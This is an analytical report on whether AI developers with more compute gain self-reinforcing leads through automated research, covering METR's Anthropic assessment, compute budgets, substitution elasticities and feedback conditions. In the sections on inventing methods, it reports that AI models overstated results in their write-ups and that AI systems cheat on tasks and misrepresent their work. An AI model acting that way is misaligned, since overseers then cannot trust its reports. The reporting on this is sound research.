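The AI Futures Project also believes that secrets leak and that compute decides the race. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, but that the American chips were spread over many companies. In its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's AI compute into a single project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. It doubts that a larger pool of Chinese researchers could make up for having less compute, because it estimates that even a thousandfold increase in top-level research labour would speed up progress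 only 25-fold.

A leader can stay ahead even if its methods spread, because it still has more chips. The American project in the scenario has 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese one. If methods spread immediately and both projects' effective compute grows tenfold a year, that advantage amounts to a lead of about two to four months. The scenario's lead of three to six months therefore requires little or no compounding.

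Ho considers a larger gap, between Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined. He asks whether developers in their position can make up a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying them, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leader.

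Ho doubts that invention favours followers. A shortage of chips may push a developer to try risky ideas that save compute, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Copying goes in both directions, since the leaders also read academic papers and study open models. It also takes time, because even a rival that understood a new method on the day of release might need a three-month training run to use it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. To Ho, only distillation seems to clearly favour followers, and he guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

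Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he doesn't rule it out. The lead could still be limited, since on the same assumptions as before, a tenfold compute gap gives a one-year lead that stays constant as long as the ratio holds. But Ho also names automated research as a wildcard. Companies with more compute can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. In April 2026 he thought that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

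### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that compute matters and that methods have spread in the past. They disagree on four points:

- How far automation has gone. The case for self-reinforcing leads needs AI systems to take over most of the research that people still do.
- What compute buys. A developer with ten times the chips may find new methods much faster, or it may spend the chips on larger tests and duplicated work.
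- Whether gains compound. This depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.
- What still leaks. Automation could close off hiring and conversation, but rivals can still study products and publications. A leader that withholds its best model gives less away, and also gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

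## How much research AI already does and what compute it uses

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much AI research is automated, because developers use new models in-house before releasing them. The most detailed public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews what developers say about the risks those systems pose. It covers a single company.

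### A doubling at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

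METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The well-specified tasks mostly have clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work.

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

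When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A mistake in the early scores could therefore produce the same numbers as a company pulling away from the field through a self-reinforcing lead.

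The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this argument fails once internal models are included. If automation does widen leads, comparisons of public models may therefore be slow to show it.

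Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

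### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. But METR thinks other factors besides AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

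Training runs are only one use of compute, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both grow fourfold, the extra labour multiplies progress by about 2.1 and the extra compute by about 1.9. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50% after allowing for a scale-up of this kind.

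This disagreement matters a lot for regulation, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute. It matters less for whether a compute lead reinforces itself, because automated researchers and experiments both run on the developer's own chips. Whether AI's share is 80% or 40%, most of the acceleration could come from Anthropic's own compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

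Researchers also need experiments to find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the rate of progress depends on the square root of each. Making efficiency grow two to three times as fast without more experiment compute would then require four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that this boost is now about tenfold.

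Cotra means by this that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

The agreement between the two numbers is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic has also given its researchers much more experiment compute, as Tadepalli expects, a smaller boost from AI would be enough. People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and other problems. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers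 to such questions.

Other outsiders have given much lower estimates. The AI safety group Redwood Research doubted in April that Anthropic's staff were even four times as fast. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold and AI progress as a whole only about 1.15-fold. If METR is right, these estimates are now too low for Anthropic, but 1.15 is just inside the range that METR got by varying its analysis of the index.

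### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates the share of the company's research that AI leads, because a company could double its pace while people still made every important decision. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic distinguishes between AI that collaborates with people and AI that leads, which makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. Its share of Anthropic's AI research and development rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

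Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate AI's part in a project, the share would be too high, but their bias would have to grow a lot within a few months to explain the whole rise.

The 26% figure is compatible with either a small speed-up or a large one. Suppose the ratings measure work by the human effort it used to take, and AI-led work now takes no human time. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would get about 1.35 times as much done as before. For a tenfold increase, the work that people still take part in would have to go more than seven times as fast, and most of the gain would come from AI as a collaborator. That fits the weaker case for self-reinforcing leads, since a company in this position still depends on many people who know its methods.

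Code is a rougher guide than either measure. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, also reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

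Less is public about other developers. OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. Chan and colleagues include it among the voluntary reports that track automated research, but call the coverage of key indicators "incomplete and uneven". They also quote an earlier statement from OpenAI that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and one from Google that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement helps much in comparing the companies, because nearly everyone at a company could use AI every day whether AI led 1% of the research or 26%.

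*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic gets a larger engineering speed-up from its best internal models than OpenAI gets from its own. It also says Anthropic's public models may be better for this work than OpenAI's internal ones. In that case, an outside company that rents Anthropic's models could be gaining more from AI than OpenAI is. Google DeepMind's staff might also be working faster with Anthropic's models than they could with Google's. If so, some research work has shifted to Anthropic's models, but Anthropic is not the only company that benefits.

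*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's access to Anthropic is a large improvement, but nobody has published an equally detailed outside assessment of OpenAI or Google for comparison.

### Inventing new methods

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen the method, and both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results reveal little about whether they could have invented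 it.

This was one task, and the models that failed at it are no longer the newest, but it tested the kind of work that matters most for leads. A company can use AI to write nearly all its code and still depend on a few people for the ideas behind its best methods. As long as it depends on them, a rival can learn a great deal by hiring them.

Chan and colleagues give examples of AI systems succeeding and failing at research. AI systems have autonomously found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and people have to step in. When an automated researcher exaggerates its results, someone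 must spend time or compute checking them.

METR's and Epoch's findings can be reconciled because METR measured how fast a company with human researchers was improving its models, while Epoch measured what AI could invent without them. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace of model improvement using AI systems that would be poor replacements for its best researchers.

### Where research compute goes

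Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures on how developers divide their research budgets. The best known is an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024. The other 90% was experiment compute, which here means any training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. Other researchers have found similar ratios at Chinese companies.

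That 90% is a share of compute, which is only part of what research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing a model. They also point out that outsiders know little about what the experiment compute consists of. The 90% figure predates most of the automation described above, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a developer now gives its AI researchers.

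In a paper dated 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues list "No data available" for research inference compute in their table of existing data. Two days later, Anthropic published its measurements, which include a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. Wheatley reports that Anthropic tracks allocation because it shows what a developer is focusing on, and because compute is one of the easier inputs for outsiders to verify. But one company's snapshot doesn't represent the whole industry, and Cunningham and colleagues are asking for detailed inference spending from several labs over time.

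The missing number matters because their method calculates the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of each input, weighted by the developer's spending on it. If a developer splits its spending evenly between staff, which grow 2.5-fold a year, and experiment compute, which grows 3.3-fold, its research effort grows about 2.9-fold a year. If a fifth of the spending goes to research inference compute that grows tenfold, and the rest is still split evenly, effort grows about 3.7-fold. With efficiency improving threefold a year, the implied r, the returns to research effort, falls from 1.04 to 0.84. These spending shares are invented, but they show that an unpublished share could determine whether r is above or below 1.

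*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, projects how a leading company would use its compute once it had automated most of its research. Running the AI researchers would take only 5 to 10%, their experiments 35%, and generating synthetic training data 20%. Most of the rest would go to training runs and serving customers. Dean warns that this part of the forecast depends heavily on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario.

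Dean's forecast divides all of a company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, while the 2024 estimate of 90% covers only R&D. Their categories also differ. Inference includes generating synthetic data as well as running AI researchers, so a company's total inference compute would be a poor measure of how many AI researchers it runs. Both sources still suggest that experiments take a large part of the compute available for research. In Dean's forecast, experiments get three and a half to seven times as much compute as the AI systems that run them.

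If Dean is roughly right, a follower could match the leader's AI workforce with a fairly small share of its compute. For example, suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 6 for AI researchers and 35 for experiments. A follower with 50 units and equally efficient models can also use 6 units for AI researchers, which is 12% of its compute instead of 6%. If it would otherwise have divided its compute in the same proportions as the leader, and it takes the extra 3 units from experiments, it has 14.5 units left for them, or about 40% of what the leader has. The follower's main disadvantage is therefore in experiments, and it could hide this for a while by reporting how many AI researchers it runs.

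### How one company could run millions of AI researchers

In its simplest form, the calculation behind the figure of millions of AI researchers from Chan and colleagues is:

number of researchers = (total compute × share) / compute per researcher

Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is a useful example, though it concerns a different date and a different kind of AI. He expects the world to have AI chips equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100s, with the largest companies each using 15 to 20% of them. Six per cent of such a company's compute is roughly a million H100s' worth. Dean thinks this could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, mostly on specialised inference chips. That is around one H100's worth of compute per copy. Counting each copy as 50 researchers, for a total of 50 million, would mean little because speed and numbers are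 not interchangeable in research.

The estimate from Chan and colleagues assumes that expert-level AI will cost the same to run as today's AI. Judging by Epoch's test, AI has not reached that level yet, and it may cost more to run when it does. A system might get there by reasoning for much longer or by choosing the best of many attempts, and either would increase the compute that each AI researcher needs. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

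If the estimate of millions is based on all of a developer's compute, the company could reach it only by stopping everything else, including the experiments its researchers would want to run. At Dean's share of 5 to 10%, each million falls to between 50,000 and 100,000, which is still far more than the thousands of people a leading company employs today.

A company doesn't need a workforce of that size for its research to stop depending on people. Even 10,000 expert-level AI researchers would outnumber the human staff of most developers, and on Dean's figures they would use well under 1% of a leading company's compute. The limit at present is what the systems can do without supervision. Until that improves, extra copies mostly give a company's human researchers more help and more output to check.

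## How much extra research extra compute buys

The most explicit estimate of how much faster a developer improves its methods with five times another's compute is a guess by a commenter on an online essay. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) claimed that the largest improvements in AI methods take a great deal of compute to develop and test. The commenter disputed much of the essay but agreed that research slows down when compute is short. They guessed that losing four-fifths of its compute would slow a developer's algorithmic progress about twofold if it kept its human researchers, and about 3.5-fold if AI systems did all the research.

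If a compute ratio of k produces a speed ratio of k^e, these guesses imply that the elasticity e is about 0.43 (ln 2 / ln 5) for human researchers and about 0.78 (ln 3.5 / ln 5) for automated ones. If these elasticities hold for other ratios, a developer with twice its rival's compute would improve its methods 1.35 times as fast before automation and 1.7 times as fast afterwards. With ten times the compute, the figures would be 2.7 and 6.

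The commenter reasons that human researchers' rate of progress is roughly proportional to the square root of their speed times the square root of compute, so five times the compute makes progress about 2.2 times as fast (5^0.5). Survey answers collected for the *AI 2027* scenario suggest an exponent for compute closer to 0.43, which would make progress about twice as fast.

With automation, compute also determines how many AI researchers the developer can run. Extra compute doesn't change how fast or how well each one thinks, and extra copies partly duplicate one another's work. The commenter assumed that five times as many researchers are worth only as much as the original number working √5 times as fast. This raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.75, so five times the compute gives a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3. The commenter rounded this up to 3.5 because they expected experiments to matter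 more once researchers are plentiful.

All of these exponents are judgements, and nobody has measured them. They imply that running five times as many experiments makes progress 2.2 times as fast, and that having five times as many AI researchers multiplies that by only a further 1.5. Even with research fully automated, most of the speedup from extra compute comes through experiments.

Company budgets offer a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company gets as much research as it can for its money, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which would put the elasticity for compute at about 0.86. The estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of developing a model would put it at 0.67 at most.

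Both figures are probably too high for this purpose. Their totals include final training runs, and progress doesn't rise in proportion to research effort. Budgets are also evidence only of what companies believe about the value of compute, though no company would spend this way if it thought chips added little.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. More researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully or working out on paper which ones to skip. But someone eventually has to test the ideas, and then adding researchers only makes the wait for chips longer.

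Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. Whitfill and Wu combine experiment compute K and research labour L into research effort F with a standard formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

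Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and a developer then gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more experiments. If σ is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula reduces to a simple product of powers, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, and most are for DeepMind and OpenAI. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

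In the first version of the model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in the companies' compute per employee. This puts the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments near the size of the company's main training runs. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

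The two versions give opposite answers because they use different prices. The price of a unit of compute fell, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies shifted their spending from people towards compute. That shift suggests that compute substitutes for labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that companies can't do without compute if it was getting more expensive.

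Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That ratio came from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute that year for experiments implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as training.

Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be off. The second is more vulnerable, because using a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

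Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, then measure how much each team achieves. This experiment would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

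### Limits on working in parallel

The AI Futures Project leans towards the view that compute and researchers are complements. It expects a thousand times as many top researchers to speed up progress only 25-fold if compute stays constant, because the researchers would have to wait for chips.

This number doesn't quite support the group's view that two to four times as much talent would barely help China. A 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies an average elasticity of about 0.47, at which four times the talent would nearly double the pace of progress. If compute limits progress more as the workforce grows, early additions help more than the average. But some of the 25-fold gain may come from having better researchers as well as more of them, so four times as many ordinary researchers would help less.

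Even with plenty of chips, it can also be hard to divide research among more researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the difference between manufacturing and research. Twice the workers and machines can make twice as many cars by repeating the same work, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

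Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit that the Jones equation lacks, since in that equation enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make the changes, test them and repeat. In his model, the available researchers and chips count only up to the amount that current tools for dividing and coordinating work can absorb.

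AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. The first is that the steps of a training run have to be done in sequence. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes faster chips or better methods. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other, learn from each other's results and spread out over the promising directions. Automated researchers should find this easier than people do, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from that. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have.

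If Trammell is right, extra compute could at some point stop speeding up research. A leader and a follower that both had more AI researchers than they could coordinate would improve their methods at about the same pace until one found a better way to organise the work. That would be better for the follower than the commenter's elasticity of 0.78 suggests. Nobody knows how close any company is to the point where extra compute stops helping.

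Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a thought experiment to argue that research labour matters more than talk of bottlenecks implies. They imagine three companies that use the same total amount of compute:

| | Time | Researchers | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800, of median quality | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000, typical of a growing AI company | 10 million |
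| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000, as good as the world's 100 best | 200,000 |

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp resembles today's AI companies and has a year to do research, while SlowCorp has less talent and only a week. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year, and Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. If losing that much time and talent slows research so much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up a lot, unless the returns happen to run out at exactly the level today's companies have reached. The third company, AutomatedCorp, has 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so one year gives them the equivalent of fifty. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that it would progress about 20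 times as fast as NormalCorp.

The symmetry may not hold. AI companies have built their methods around the mix of people and chips they have, so SlowCorp might do badly only because it has to use methods designed for a different mix. If SlowCorp had always worked with few people and enormous numbers of chips, it would have automated its experiments years ago. And if near-frontier experiments are the real constraint, the three companies differ much less than they appear to, because they all have the same total compute for running those experiments.

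Much of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from the speed and quality of its researchers, which depend on the model and the type of chip. A follower with an equally good model and a fifth as many of the same chips would have researchers who were just as fast and clever, but fewer of them. Greenblatt and Lifland could therefore be right about the 20-fold speed-up even if a fivefold compute lead gave a much smaller advantage.

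### Spending on the NanoGPT speedrun

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start repeating each other. He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, as the problem. METR published a related comparison in July 2026, but it tested the effect of letting an agent spend more money rather than having more agents work at once.

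METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make progress. Two of the contest's most successful participants reported how long six of their improvements had taken. From this and a rough estimate by an AI model, METR concluded that cutting training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had AI agents start from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 each on model use and chips combined. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which paying people becomes more cost-effective than running the agent.

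GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when rechecked. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so beyond a few thousand dollars at most, money was better spent on people. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

For the better agents, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same further gain, so going from $2,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $400 to $2,000. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

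The human contestants used little compute. The two whom METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. For the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, which let every agent use 32 chips at any time.

Compute is likely to matter more at the frontier than in this contest, where a complete training run takes under two minutes, so anyone can test an idea for very little money. Checking an idea for a frontier model can cost millions of dollars.

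### Improvements that work best at scale

Compute matters more if the best ideas help only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) examines the combined effect of improvements to language model training between 2012 and 2023, starting from the older LSTM design. For tiny training runs of about 10^16 operations, these improvements might cut the compute needed 20-fold. For runs of about 10^22 operations, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023, they cut it 3,360-fold.

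Two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352 at the 2023 scale. A better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data contributed a factor of 3.7. The old rule allocated too little to data, which hardly mattered in small runs but wasted more and more compute as runs grew. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of 2.6.

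The 2023 figures are extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their estimate of the difference in how the two designs scale by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that past progress has favoured large scales, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for a resulting compute bottleneck shaky.

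Rival developers are much less than a million times apart in compute, so their gains from the same innovation differ by much less than 20 and 3,360 do. By the paper's figures, the gain from the modern transformer design over the LSTM grows by about 63% each time training compute grows 4.1-fold. A developer with five times its rival's training compute would therefore get about 1.75 times as much from the same innovation, an advantage the rival can't remove by learning the method.

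Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix. Let A stand for the quality of a developer's methods and T for its training compute. Capability C is then:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better methods help only as far as a developer has enough training compute to use them. Beyond that limit, C = T². Two developers with identical, excellent methods and a fivefold difference in training compute would differ in C by a factor of 25, whereas the usual formula, C = A × T, gives a factor of five. Even with perfect spillover of methods, the follower would therefore be further behind in C than in chips.

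Gundlach and colleagues think developers might need large experiments to find such improvements, because an idea that helps a lot at scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Josephson makes the same argument more strongly. He distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. In his team's tests on a model of 165 million parameters, three improvements of the first kind together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. He credits the second kind, above all the transformer, with reductions of 10- to 50-fold or more, and infers that organisations with large-scale compute have a significant research advantage.

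The commenter mainly objects that an improvement can work best at large scale and still be easy to find at small scale. Researchers found the transformer and two of the other large advances Josephson discusses in experiments that used about seven orders of magnitude less compute than frontier training runs in 2025. Only one of the improvements Josephson's team tested, multi-query attention, was supposed to depend on scale. It reduces the memory a model needs and makes finished models cheaper to run, but the team measured its effect on training efficiency, so it is no surprise that they found no benefit.

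Tom Davidson of Forethought has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world runs fewer frontier-scale experiments. Josephson replies that at a leading company, "small" can now mean an experiment on hundreds of H100s, which is small next to a frontier training run but more than most outsiders could afford.

The historical examples support the commenter's view, but they are unusual. An advance as large as the transformer is easier to notice in a small test than one that saves 20%, and companies may now depend on many smaller improvements. A follower can probably still discover important ideas with little compute, but has more trouble confirming which ones will work in its largest models. Developers with more compute can check more ideas and make fewer expensive mistakes.

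### Experiments use the developer's own chips

A shortage of compute for experiments is a good reason to doubt that a developer could speed up its research enormously just by running more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. But the experiments also run on the developer's chips, so the shortage makes its progress depend on how much compute it has.

Whitfill and Wu's formula shows this clearly. The table gives the increase in research effort for a developer that starts with equal amounts of both inputs, weighted equally:

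| Elasticity of substitution | Five times the researchers, same experiments | Five times the researchers and five times the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| 0 | no increase | 5 times |

People who debate self-sustaining acceleration are arguing about the middle column. A developer with five times its rival's compute is in the right-hand column, where σ makes no difference. Because some work is duplicated, five times the effort brings less than five times the progress (the commenter's figure is 3.5), but the leader keeps a large advantage even if researchers can't replace experiments at all. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which rules out acceleration driven by software alone, progress in methods still depends entirely on investment in compute.

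The main exception is a leader that uses its extra chips to train larger models. If only near-frontier experiments count, training runs five times as large cancel out the extra experiment compute and put the leader back in the middle column. If its training runs were only 2.2 times as large as the follower's, it could run 2.2 times as many relevant experiments, splitting its lead between bigger models and faster research. Leaders probably choose something in between, which makes their advantage in methods smaller than their chip counts suggest.

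Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on the link between research compute and progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay what they call the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company's disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would be about a 4.3-fold reduction, which at an elasticity of 0.78 would slow algorithmic progress roughly threefold. If one company did this and an equally large rival did not, the rival would gain a research advantage nearly as large as the one from having five times the compute.

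## Whether each advance speeds up the next

With five times its rival's compute, a developer might improve its methods two to four times as fast. Better methods give it more or better automated researchers, which should find the next improvement sooner. But later improvements are harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps speeding up only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

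### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research, r, already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Research effort includes experiments as well as human and AI researchers.

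The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable. It depends on how much of the research AI can do and whether a shortage of something else, such as compute for experiments, slows it. Cunningham and colleagues think this response is the hardest of the three to measure.

The response of capability to efficiency is how much more capable a company's models become when its methods improve and its training compute stays the same. Only capability at AI research matters to the feedback, which would work just as well if a model got much better at speeding up training runs but no better at running a business.

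Suppose a developer's efficiency rises by 1%. Its models become more capable, which increases its research effort and raises its efficiency again. If each rise is larger than the one before, progress accelerates. If each rise is 0.6 times the one before, the first 1% leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. So feedback that is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration can still make an advantage in methods two and a half times as large.

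### A 15% threshold and a 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency, research staff and chips have all grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume doubling efficiency has the same effect. The response of capability to efficiency is therefore about 6.5 in the units of their formula.

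With these values, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

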